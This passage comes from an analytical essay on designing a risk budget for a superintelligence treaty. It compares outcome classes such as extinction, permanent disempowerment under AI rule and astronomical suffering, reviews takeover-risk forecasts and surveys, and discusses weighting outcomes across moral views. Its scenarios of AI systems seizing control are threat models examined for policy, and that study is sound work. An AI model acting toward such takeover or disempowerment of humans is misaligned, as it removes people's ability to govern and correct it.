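The order has no effect on the total, but it does affect the size of each class, which matters if the classes have different weights or limits. Putting the worst outcomes first prevents a mild label from hiding a terrible future. Applied to the candidates for a risk budget, the method might look like this:

| Order | Class | Futures that belong in it |
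|---|---|---|
| 1 | Astronomical suffering | Any future that meets the entry for suffering, even if all humans die |
| 2 | Extinction | All humans die, without astronomical suffering |
| 3 | Irreversible collapse | People survive but can never rebuild civilization |
| 4 | Permanent disempowerment | Civilization continues, but no human can overrule the AI systems in charge |
| 5 | Extreme power concentration | A small group of people rules everyone else and nobody can remove it |
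| 6 | Value lock-in | Many people share power but can never change a basic law or goal |

The five candidates do not include irreversible collapse. A budget limited to them would not count a disaster that left a few million people farming by hand forever, because humanity would be neither extinct nor under anyone's control. A drafter could leave collapse out, but should do so deliberately.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also separates permanent losses that follow a worldwide catastrophe from those that may happen without one, such as gradual disempowerment. If there is a 4% chance of catastrophe and a 75% chance of recovering from it, the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe is 1%. A 2% chance of permanent loss without any catastrophe would bring the total to 3%, and an assessor who studied only catastrophes would miss two-thirds of it.

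The chance of recovering from a catastrophe is a poor measure of safety by itself. Suppose a new safeguard prevents mostly recoverable catastrophes, so that the chance of catastrophe falls from 4% to 1.8% and the chance of an irreversible catastrophe falls from 1% to 0.8%. The chance of recovery would drop from 75% to 56%, even though the world had become safer.

### Christiano's and Nesov's estimates

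In 2023, Paul Christiano published estimates that show what happens when a list grows. He considered the ten years after someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. His figures divide into four classes:

| Class | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% | 20% |
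| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% | 31% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% | 46% |

Counting every irreversible failure more than doubles the risk compared with counting only mass death. With a threshold of 25%, superintelligence would be permissible under only the narrowest of these lists.

Christiano's 20% is the probability that more than half of people die, and he gave no figure for extinction. One reader guessed that fewer than 70% of mass-death cases would end in extinction, which would put the risk of extinction below 14%. Christiano also said he had been imprecise in treating mass death without a takeover as almost the same as extinction. Humanity might fully recover from a war that killed 60% of people, in which case the war would not belong in the 46%.

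The time windows don't match exactly either. The figures for deaths cover ten years, but Christiano gave no period for his 22% chance of a takeover. He later said he expected nearly all of that risk to fall within the same ten years. An AI could still take over in the eighth year and kill most people in the twelfth, so some takeovers that seem to leave people alive might belong in the first row, though moving them there wouldn't change the total.

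Christiano warned readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next. His numbers also describe the world he expected, including whatever efforts people would make to prevent a takeover, whereas a risk budget requires the probability that remains for a particular project with its safeguards in place. The two could differ greatly, since he put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, but said it would be about 50% if nobody tried to prevent one.

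One reader objected that Christiano had divided all futures into good ones and irreversibly ruined ones. This division leaves out a future in which a cruel dictator rules for a thousand years and then loses power, giving humanity another chance.

Vladimir Nesov's estimates change more when permanent disempowerment is added. He puts the chance of extinction on the current path at 10–30%, and the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 90–95%. At least two-thirds of the combined risk therefore comes from futures in which humanity survives. He worries that people who aim only to prevent extinction will end up supporting plans that lead to disempowerment.

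His 90–95% would be too high for a budget entry limited to human affairs, because it includes futures in which people still govern themselves but lose the distant galaxies. An assessor who agreed with all his forecasts would have to subtract the probability of those futures, which he doesn't give.

Other forecasters see little difference between the narrow and wide lists. According to a reader of Christiano's estimates, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put the overall chance of doom at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so extinction makes up at least three-quarters of his total. But the reader's own figures were 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. A treaty can't use a standard multiplier to convert an extinction threshold into a wider one, because forecasters disagree so much about how likely the other bad outcomes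 are.

### When a longer list changes the decision

Adding an outcome changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the total risk without it and the total with it. Under a 1% limit on total risk, adding outcomes would not change Christiano's or Nesov's decision, since both would already reject the project on the narrowest list.

The 2022 forecasting tournament shows who would be affected. It used precise definitions and asked the same groups of people about AI killing at least 10% of humanity and about AI causing extinction. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes the medians from The Economist.

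| Forecaster | Narrow list | Wide list | Result with a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov | 10–30%, extinction | 90–95%, extinction or disempowerment | Fails on both |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20%, most people die | 46%, any irreversible failure | Fails on both |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3%, extinction | 12%, at least 10% of people die | Fails on both |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38%, extinction | 2.1%, at least 10% of people die | Passes on the narrow list only |

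The superforecasters were the least worried group, and the only one whose result depends on how many bad outcomes are counted. A government that thinks AI is fairly safe should therefore care more about which outcomes count than one that expects disaster. The choice of outcomes would also matter more to worried governments if safety research had reduced the risk to around 1%, which is when a conditional ban is likely to come up for review.

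The choice of forecasters can still matter more than the choice of outcomes to list. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%, about 170 times less. By comparison, widening the list of outcomes in the tournament multiplied the experts' estimate by four and the superforecasters' by between five and six. A treaty that defined the outcomes well but had no rule for choosing the assessors would leave the larger disagreement in place.

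### How wording changes survey answers

A drafter might look to large surveys to estimate how much risk each outcome adds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the best-known one, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The group randomly assigned each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

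| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause disaster, so the median answer to the question about control should have been no higher than the median for the general question, but it was twice as high. The groups were random, so differences between them probably don't explain the gap, especially since the 2022 survey had produced the same medians. Perhaps mentioning control reminded people of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked.

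Answers to a separate question support the same conclusion. Participants assumed that AI able to outperform humans at every task would exist, then divided 100% among possible effects, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction and severe disempowerment should both count as "extremely bad", so that category should receive at least as much probability as participants gave in the general question about those two outcomes. Both medians were 5%, but the mean was 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for the general question. People may assign less probability to a disaster when they have to divide 100% among several outcomes, some of them good.

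*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that the medians might be similar because most of the "extremely bad" probability was for extinction or disempowerment. That is possible, but the means make it doubtful that participants thought of the categories as parts of one whole.

None of these questions separates extinction from disempowerment. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, says nobody knows how much of the probability was for literal extinction. It says the share may be low, since some participants mentioned other dangers in their written comments. The survey therefore can't show how much a budget's total would grow if it counted disempowerment as well as extinction.

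The way people are asked to answer also affects their estimates. In another study, participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results, because a researcher who really meant 0.0001% would probably have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%, and because participants who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. These are good reasons to think that respondents sincerely meant 5%, though their estimate could still be wrong.

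Who answers the question matters at least as much as how it is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event on the subject a version of the general question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend, the organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and more than two years of rapid progress had passed, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the difference.

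In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security asked participants for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One critic said the organizers had invited people who already thought alike, and guessed that these people represented about 30% of thinking in the field.

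The comments show that the 59 people were not all estimating the same thing. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like those alive today remained. Another excluded a deliberate handover to AI successors that shared many of our values. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time even now. A fourth put extinction below 10% and said that disempowerment was much more likely but might not make the future bad. A risk budget that used the 25% could therefore count futures that this person wouldn't consider bad.

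The question also left out rule by a small group of people, unless participants counted it as disempowerment. Yet 43 of the 59 wanted their field to spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state, and they agreed more strongly on this risk than on any other.

Assessors could avoid many of these problems by defining each class in writing and giving each a separate probability over the same period. Others could then check the answers for contradictions. If an assessor gives 10% to disasters from loss of control and 5% to all disasters from AI, at least one figure has to change before either goes into the budget.

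### Wide definitions and high tolerance

People who define doom broadly don't necessarily demand a lower risk of it. An informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum had two questions: what is the mildest scenario you would call doom, and what is the lowest probability of doom that would make developing artificial general intelligence unacceptable? The options for the first ranged from catastrophic suffering, through extinction and bloodless AI rule, to a richer but more unequal world.

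About 80% of the 21 people who answered the first question didn't count disempowerment as doom. The median answer for the lowest unacceptable probability was 1%, but only five to seven people answered that question, so this is very weak evidence of general opinion.

One participant counted it as doom if AI took control without violence and prevented people from settling space, even if human welfare rose rapidly. Under this wide definition, he thought development would become unacceptable only at an 80% probability of doom. He put the chance of disempowerment at 60% and the chance of a catastrophe with mass deaths at only 15%, and he expected AI rulers to help end poverty, aging and factory farming. He still wanted developers to pause before building superintelligence to make it safer.

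His 80% threshold was 80 times the median of 1%, but he wasn't necessarily more willing to risk people's lives, because most of what he called doom was a future in which people lived well. If a treaty adopted his 80% but counted only extinction as doom, it would permit a risk he had never accepted. A treaty that combined the 1% with his list would forbid a 2% chance of comfortable AI rule, which most of the other participants didn't regard as doom.

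A critic of the poll said that choosing an acceptable probability of doom was morally the same as choosing how many people to kill on average, and that a million and a billion were both monstrous answers. In reply, the poll's author asked about the billions of people who might die over the coming decades without AI, and about other threats to human survival that AI might prevent. The critic's objection is strong when doom means extinction, but it fails when the definition includes bloodless AI rule, because the probability no longer corresponds to a number of deaths.

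### An extension of Bostrom's model

Bostrom's simplest model compares 40 more years of life without superintelligence to 1,400 years after a successful launch, and tolerates a risk of extinction of up to 97%. It has no outcome worse than immediate death. The extension below is an illustration and not part of his paper. It adds one terrible outcome with probability y, and gives it a value of −V years of good life for each person alive today. If x is still the probability of extinction, launching is better when

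(1 − x − y) × 1,400 − y × V > 40

A value of −14,000 could represent a life of 1,400 years in which each year is ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good. A 1% chance of such a life would lower the highest tolerable risk of extinction from 97% to about 86%. If each year were 100 times as bad, the value would be −140,000, and a 1% chance of that life would make any launch unacceptable, even with no risk of extinction.

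| Value of the added outcome per person | Highest tolerable extinction risk if the added outcome has a 1% chance | Highest tolerable chance of the added outcome if extinction is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the same as immediate death | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| −1,400 years | 95.1% | 48.6% |
| −14,000 years | 86.1% | 8.8% |
| −140,000 years | No launch is acceptable | 0.96% |

The 1% chance would lower the limit from 97% to 86%, using up as much of the permitted risk as an 11% chance of extinction would. That fall may look small because the original limit is so high. In the version where Bostrom discounts future years by 3% annually, the limit would also fall by 11 percentage points, from 44% to 33%, which would remove a quarter of the permitted risk.

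The results depend almost completely on V, and nobody knows what it should be. Someone who would accept one year of torture in exchange for ten good years would choose a very different V from someone who would refuse any such trade. The calculation also leaves out any new minds that might suffer, and these could be most of the victims of astronomical suffering.

Comfortable life under AI rule creates the opposite problem. If the AIs kept people healthy for 1,400 years, this future would count as a complete success in the model, so adding disempowerment to the list would change nothing. Assigning such a life a lower quality has little effect. Suppose people value a year under AI rule half as much as a year of freedom, and a launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of producing permanent AI rule. The launch then averages 350 years of free life, far more than 40, so it is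 the better choice under the model even though it has no chance of leaving humans both alive and free.

A measure of life expectancy can include a loss of freedom only as a lower quality of life, so it can't represent the view that nobody should trade self-government for extra years. Drafters who hold that view need a separate reason to count disempowerment and a different method for deciding how much of it to tolerate.

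### The same list for the baseline

Any outcome that counts against building superintelligence must also count in the baseline. A dictatorship is just as bad if it arises under a ban. If assessors counted dictatorship only in the world with superintelligence, they would blame the technology for a danger that might exist anyway.

The table gives invented probabilities for the coming century, using classes that don't overlap.

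| Outcome | With superintelligence | Baseline | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.9% | 0.4% | +0.5 points |
| Permanent disempowerment | 1.2% | 0.5% | +0.7 points |
| Extreme power concentration | 1.5% | 1.9% | −0.4 points |
| Total | 3.6% | 2.8% | +0.8 points |

With the full list in both columns, the project adds 0.8 percentage points and would meet a 1% limit on added risk. If the baseline included only extinction, the project would appear to add 3.2 points and would exceed the limit.

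The table also shows that a longer list of outcomes doesn't always make the test stricter. In the example, the project passes with 0.5 points of added risk if the budget counts only extinction. It fails with 1.2 points if the budget also counts disempowerment, but passes again if power concentration is added, because superintelligence reduces that risk. Counting more outcomes can therefore lower the added risk, though never the total risk.

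The entry is negative because, as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues, a pause could concentrate power. If a moratorium exempted national security, AI development would move from companies to the military, where there is less democratic oversight and perhaps a higher risk of a coup. A worldwide ban would need a strong enforcement agency, which might push governments toward totalitarianism. Bostrom presents these as possible failures and gives no probabilities. It is unclear whether they outweigh the power that superintelligence would give its owners, so an assessor could reasonably enter a positive number instead.

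He also expects the background risk to humanity's survival to rise as other powerful technologies appear, so an assessor shouldn't assume that the present yearly risk will stay the same for a century. Existing advanced AI would also remain dangerous during a pause, and superintelligence might have helped to control it.

The tournament's figures suggest how much the baseline can change depending on which outcomes are counted. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the superforecasters gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction. Subtracting their estimates for AI leaves about 6.9% for catastrophe and 0.6% for extinction from other causes. These remainders are approximate because the medians of two questions may come from different people.

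Suppose safe superintelligence would prevent half of these other disasters. If the list included only extinction, AI would add 0.38 percentage points of risk and remove about 0.31, a small net increase. If the list also included catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity, AI would add 2.1 points and remove about 3.45, so building it would reduce the overall risk. The experts, however, gave AI a 12% chance of causing such a catastrophe and put the total from all causes at 20%, which leaves 8% for the others. Preventing half of that would remove 4 points, so AI would still add a net 8 points.

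More recent forecasts could support similar comparisons. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated the chance that a catastrophe from any source kills more than 10% of people, and separately the chance that AI directly causes such a catastrophe. Subtracting one from the other would not give the baseline, because the forecasters assumed that AI development continues, and AI could make a war or a pandemic more likely without directly causing it. To estimate the baseline, forecasters would have to answer the same questions again, assuming an effective ban is in force.

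A government that votes to keep a ban can't be sure the ban will prevent superintelligence. Bostrom warns that development might continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries. He adds that if hardware and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. If a ban has a 10% chance of failing, and the resulting project would then have a 20% chance of ending in a counted catastrophe, keeping the ban adds a 2% risk. Drafters could report this figure next to the baseline, so that governments can see both the risk of a world without superintelligence and the added risk from a ban that might fail.

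## Weighting outcomes that differ in badness

Weighting outcomes by how bad they are lets a risk budget count comfortable AI rule as less bad than extinction and a future full of misery as worse. But two people who both give dictatorship a weight of 0.5 may mean different things by it, so drafters have to agree on what a weight measures before they argue about its size.

### What a weight measures

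Suppose a good future has the value 1 and extinction has the value 0. An outcome with the value v then has the badness weight

w = 1 − v

A dictatorship that preserves a fifth of what makes a good future valuable has a value of 0.2 and a weight of 0.8. A future worse than extinction has a negative value, so its weight is above 1. If its value is −10, its weight is 11.

The numbers 0 and 1 are only a convention, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. If someone starts from another scale, on which a good future has the value G, extinction has the value X and the outcome has the value V, the weight is

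w = (G − V) / (G − X)

A bad outcome's weight is what we lose if we get it instead of a good future, divided by what we lose through extinction. Greaves points out that such fractions don't require a natural zero point, so nobody has to decide what an empty universe is worth in itself.

A project passes if its weighted total, the sum of each outcome's probability times its weight, is no higher than the threshold. If every future outside the list has a value of 1, the project's expected value is 1 minus the weighted total. A project with a weighted total of 2% is therefore as bad, on average, as a 2% chance of extinction and a 98% chance of a good future.

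This reasoning assumes it is sensible to judge a gamble by its average result. A government that wants to be more cautious about unlikely disasters can choose a lower threshold. If the budget limits added risk, assessors should apply the same weights to the baseline and subtract its weighted total.

### Gambles and trade-offs

Health researchers have measured something very similar for decades by giving each illness a disability weight, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* (Wiedermann and Frick, 2014) describes the main ways to find these weights, and drafters could adapt several of these methods.

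In a standard gamble, a person chooses between staying ill for certain and taking a treatment that will either cure or kill them. If they find the two options equally good when the treatment has an 80% chance of success, the illness has a value of 0.8. For a risk budget, the person would choose between comfortable AI rule for certain and a gamble between a good future and extinction. The weight of AI rule is the highest risk of extinction they would accept to escape it. This helps catch careless answers, because anyone who gives AI rule a weight of 0.9 should be willing to accept a 90% chance of extinction to avoid it.

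An outcome worse than extinction needs a different question, in which the person chooses between certain extinction and a gamble that leads to either a good future or the terrible outcome. If r is the highest chance of the terrible outcome they would accept, that outcome's weight is 1/r. Someone who would accept at most a 1 in 11 chance gives it a weight of 11.

Critics cited by Wiedermann and Frick say that the standard gamble measures people's attitude to risk more than how bad an illness is. In a risk budget, this could distort the weights in both directions. A person who dislikes gambling would put up with AI rule to avoid a small risk of extinction, which makes AI rule look milder than they think it is. The same person would choose certain extinction over a small risk of a terrible future, which makes the terrible future look worse than they think it is.

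A time trade-off compares outcomes without using gambles. If someone thinks seven healthy years are as good as ten years with frequent headaches, a year with headaches is worth 0.7 healthy years. A drafter could similarly ask how many years of free civilization, followed by extinction, would be as good as a thousand years under AI rule. The answer would depend partly on how much people care about the distant future.

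In a person trade-off, people choose which of two groups to help. Imagine that 100 planets like Earth face extinction, others face permanent dictatorship, and a rescuer can save only one group. If someone has no preference between the groups when 125 planets face dictatorship, they give dictatorship a weight of 100/125, or 0.8, relative to extinction.

The same person can give very different answers to these questions. In *Trading people versus trading time* (2005), Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues interviewed 64 members of the American public, who were asked to think aloud. One group first compared years of life with and without paraplegia. Their median answer implied that saving 130 people with paraplegia was as good as saving 100 healthy people. But when asked directly whose lives to save, 91% valued people with paraplegia and healthy people equally. Many had thought about their own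 lives when comparing years, and about equality or discrimination when choosing whom to save.

A treaty decides on behalf of other people, so the person trade-off seems closer to the real decision. One drawback is that people who believe every planet has an equal right to rescue might give both extinction and dictatorship a weight of 1, even if they would much rather live under a dictator than die.

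Some people won't trade at all. Damschroder and colleagues also asked how many people would have to be cured of moderate leg pain to do as much good as curing 100 people of severe shortness of breath. At least a quarter of those asked thought no number was enough. One woman would cure the 100 and "let the six billion deal with it". *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods*, a study of mental well-being, reports that nine participants would not give up any years of life to improve certain states. One participant's answers implied that some states had a value of minus infinity.

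Weights above 1 are common in medicine too. In *Dealing with the health state ‘dead’ when using discrete choice experiments*, about half of the participants rated at least one health state as worse than death.

Simple ratings would be much easier to collect. But as *Review of disability weight studies* explains, people don't have to give anything up when they rate outcomes, so their ratings can't show which trades they would accept. If a panel rates extinction 10 out of 10 for badness and dictatorship 7, dictatorship doesn't necessarily have a weight of 0.7. For written surveys, Wiedermann and Frick recommend a limited number of simple comparisons, in which people only say which of two states is worse. Statisticians can turn the answers into weights, but they need a model of how people choose.

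### Who should choose the weights

Drafters could ask experts to set the weights. According to *Describing the Development of a Health State Valuation Protocol*, medical experts made the person trade-offs for a 1996 study of the global burden of disease. *A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies* lists the choice of judges as one of five basic decisions that shape the results.

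AI researchers may know better than others what life under AI rule would be like, but that doesn't make them better judges of how bad it would be. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that people who work to reduce existential risk consistently thought extinction far worse than a disaster with survivors, while most of the public did not. It therefore seems better for experts to describe the outcomes and for a broader panel, perhaps of randomly chosen citizens from many countries, to weigh them.

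### How people compare extinction with other disasters

Schubert and colleagues asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Depending on the group, 78% to 92% ranked them in that order, from best to worst. These participants then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dying or that between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

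| What participants read | Found extinction uniquely bad, UK | Found extinction uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three outcomes | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Any survivors eventually build a utopia | 77% | 67% |

These answers limit the badness weight a person can give a disaster that kills 80% of people. Suppose no catastrophe has weight 0, the disaster has weight w, and extinction has weight 1. The gap between no catastrophe and the disaster is then w, and the gap between the disaster and extinction is 1 − w. Someone who thinks the first gap is greater must therefore give the disaster a weight above 0.5. About three-quarters of the British participants thought the first gap was greater when they read only the three outcomes,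 but only about a quarter did when told that the survivors would go on to build a utopia.

The researchers assigned participants to these groups at random, so the wording almost certainly caused the difference. In an earlier American sample, people expected the future to be about as good as the present. The description of utopia gave the participants who read it a reason to think extinction would destroy much more. Drafters who ask for weights therefore need to describe the good future that has the value 1, or participants will each imagine their own.

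In Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, about 70% of participants in both the United States and China said extinction in the next century would be bad. Roughly a quarter of the Americans said it would be neither good nor bad, and 6.5% said it would be good. If those who answered "neither" meant this literally, they can't use the scale, because they would give extinction the same value as a good future and the formula would divide by zero.

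The same study raises doubts about whether people reason the way a weighted total requires. The researchers gave one group 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying an event's probability by its consequences, and told them to use the method. The training made no difference to how much priority participants gave to preventing extinction over issues such as healthcare and education. In another experiment, participants first considered a threat to a city of one million people. This lowered the probability at which they thought extinction should become society's top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but again didn't change their priorities. Participants may already have weighed probability and consequences in roughly this way, or their priorities may have been fixed. A government that relies on a weighted total shouldn't assume that the public will accept the result just because the public supplied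 the weights.

Neither study compared extinction with a dystopia. Coleman and colleagues leave comparisons with other catastrophes to future research, so a drafter can't use their results to determine whether most people would weight permanent dictatorship at 0.2 or 2.

### Happiness against suffering

There is better evidence on how people weigh happiness against suffering. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked 474 Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some of whom felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said that about 75% of the people had to be happy for the world to be better than no world. A second version, in which everyone was happy for part of their life and suffered for the rest, gave the same result.

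A ratio of three to one implies that a tortured life is about three times as bad as a happy life is good. If a world where everyone is happy has a value of 1, an equally large world where everyone is tortured would have a value of −3 and a weight of 4, which is the difference between the two values. If the bad world had ten times as many inhabitants, its value would be −30 and its weight 31. Population size can therefore matter more than the ratio, so a drafter has to specify both.

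Participants may simply have thought that torture is more intense than love. In a follow-up, Caviola and colleagues used a scale from −100 for the worst suffering imaginable to +100 for the greatest bliss. The required share of happy people was still 72% when the happiness and suffering were both extreme, and 65% when both were mild.

Other questions give far more extreme ratios. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study by other researchers in which 14 people could press a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give someone else ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. Everyone refused, and the least pleasure anyone would accept in exchange was 800 minutes. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports a survey of 99 people in which about 45% said that no number of extra happy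 years would persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering.

The figures 3 and 800 may differ because judging a world is different from causing harm. The question about worlds is more suitable for a budget that compares a project with a baseline, because it treats building superintelligence and keeping a ban in the same way. Building superintelligence is an action, like pressing the button, but a government that keeps a ban also makes a choice with victims if people die of diseases that superintelligence would have cured.

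People can also reject their first answers on reflection. Some participants thought that adding more suffering people to a miserable world would improve it, as long as the newcomers suffered slightly less than average. A drafter who took this literally would give a future a lower weight because it contained more victims. Encouraging participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the world with the better total. A panel should therefore see what its weights imply, and have a chance to change them, before they are written into a treaty.

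### Weights from an economic model

Economists can derive weights from assumptions about what people value, without surveying anyone. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, rank the possible results of AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. The best is "cornucopia", in which AI takes over, shares human goals and makes the economy grow very fast. Below it is a world where humans stay in charge and growth continues at about 1.75% a year. They give extinction a value of 0.

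They then use what is in effect a standard gamble to calculate the highest risk of immediate extinction that would be worth taking for a chance of cornucopia. With growth of 30% a year under AI and future well-being discounted at 3% a year, that risk is 45% if every doubling of people's consumption adds the same amount of well-being. But if well-being approaches a ceiling as people get richer, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, it is about 1 in 100,000.

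If cornucopia has the value 1, ordinary growth under human control has a weight of either 0.45 or 0.00001, depending on the assumption used. With a weight of 0.45, a drafter who used cornucopia as the standard would treat a peaceful and prosperous future as almost half as bad as extinction. It seems safer to use a more modest good future as the standard, for the same reason that Greaves measures losses against the future we can expect now.

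The discount rate can also produce strange weights. In the version of the model without a ceiling, certain extinction 42 years after an AI takeover would be just as good as ordinary growth forever, because people would become so rich before they died. With a ceiling, humanity would have to survive for 379 years for the exchange to be worthwhile. Few people would accept 42 years, so drafters should check results like these before taking weights from the model.

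Growiec and Prettner's model doesn't help weight the worst or the most disputed outcomes. It assumes that nobody's well-being can fall below zero, so no future can be worse than extinction. It also counts both permanent disempowerment and extinction as "AI doom", which in practice gives both a weight of 1.

### One project and three sets of weights

The table applies the formula to an invented project. The classes don't overlap, and everyone involved agrees on their probabilities. The weights are also invented, but they are meant to be plausible for someone who holds each view.

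| Outcome | Probability | Weight, total view | Weight, person-affecting view | Weight, suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Permanent disempowerment | 1% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rule by a few people | 0.5% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Other value lock-in | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Astronomical suffering | 0.05% | 11 | 5 | 100 |
| **Weighted total** | | **2.6%** | **1.2%** | **5.5%** |

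On the total view, the weighted risk is 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.55 = 2.6%. With a threshold of 2%, the project passes only with the person-affecting weights.

Disempowerment contributes the most with the total-view weights, because losing control could waste most of the future's value. It contributes only 0.2 points with the person-affecting weights, which are based on the assumption that people alive today would probably live comfortably under AI rule. With the suffering-focused weights, astronomical suffering contributes 5 of the 5.5 points, although it makes up only 2% of the combined probability of all five outcomes.

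The suffering-focused result therefore depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. If the chance of astronomical suffering were 0.01% instead of 0.05%, the total would fall to 1.5% and the project would pass. An assessor would have to distinguish between these two probabilities to know whether the project meets the threshold.

### The problem of a shared unit

Extinction has a weight of 1 by definition, but only 0.1 in the suffering-focused column. Someone with this view who used their own scale would have to multiply the whole column by ten, which would give astronomical suffering a weight of 1,000 and make the weighted total 55%. They could truthfully say that the project was as bad as a 55% chance of extinction, because they don't think extinction is especially bad.

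It would be misleading to compare that 55% with a threshold of 2%, because the people who chose 2% probably thought that extinction was terrible. The column in the table instead uses a shared unit, the badness of extinction as supporters of the total view see it. The formula for this column becomes

w = k × (1 − v)

where k is how bad extinction is on the suffering-focused view, measured in the shared unit. In the example, k is 0.1.

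Philosophers dispute whether anyone can find the right value of k. A moral view can rank outcomes and indicate how much worse one is than another, but it doesn't specify how its scale of badness compares with another view's. Comparing the scales is a little like comparing two patients' pain ratings of "7 out of 10", except that a brain scan couldn't help even in principle.

Some people also deny that suffering and happiness can be measured in the same unit. *Compassionate Principlism*, a paper on medical ethics, treats them as separate and impossible to convert into each other. It cites Karl Popper, who thought that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, while nothing similar calls on us to make a happy person happier. If the paper is right, a good future can't make up for a terrible one at any exchange rate, so nobody can calculate weights by placing the two on a single scale.

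A similar but less obvious problem affects the other two columns. Both give extinction a weight of 1, but the views behind them differ on how much extinction destroys. Someone with a person-affecting view counts the loss to about eight billion people. Someone with the total view might use Bostrom's estimate of at least 10^16 future lives, which is over a million times more. Setting both at 1 doesn't matter while each person judges the project by their own column, but it gives the two views roughly equal influence when someone combines the columns.

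Drafters could choose a different unit, such as each view's own worst outcome. They would then divide the total-view column by 11, the person-affecting column by 5 and the suffering-focused column by 100. The weighted totals would be 0.24%, 0.24% and 0.055%. The suffering-focused total would go from highest to lowest, although none of the underlying judgments had changed.

### Averaging across moral views

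One way to act under moral disagreement is to take a weighted average of the different views' evaluations. Each view could be weighted by how likely it is to be correct or by how many people hold it. Philosophers call the approach that weights by likelihood "maximizing expected choiceworthiness". *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, discusses it among other approaches.

With equal shares, the example project has an average of 3.1% and fails. If the person-affecting view has a share of 60%, the total view 30% and the suffering-focused view 10%, the average is 2.05% and the project narrowly fails. Moving five percentage points from the suffering-focused view to the total view would lower the average to 1.9%, and the project would pass.

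Averaging lets every view affect the result and counts a strong concern for more than a mild preference. Its main weakness is that the view with the largest numbers can dominate. If drafters used the suffering-focused total of 55% without converting it, a 5% share for that view would add 2.75 points, and the project would fail even if everyone else thought it completely safe. If a view gave astronomical suffering a weight of 10,000 in the shared unit, a 1% share would add 5 points.

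Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call this problem "fanaticism": a theory that someone considers extremely unlikely can determine their decision if it assigns high enough stakes. It can be reasonable to act on small probabilities, as people do when they insure their homes against fire. But homeowners know roughly what their homes are worth, whereas in a weighted average of moral views, the huge stakes may come entirely from the choice of unit.

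Drafters could limit the problem by capping all weights, for instance at 100. The cap would be arbitrary, and people who sincerely believe that some outcome is a thousand times as bad as extinction would object. But negotiators could see the cap and argue about it, whereas they could easily overlook the effect of a unit.

### A parliament of moral views

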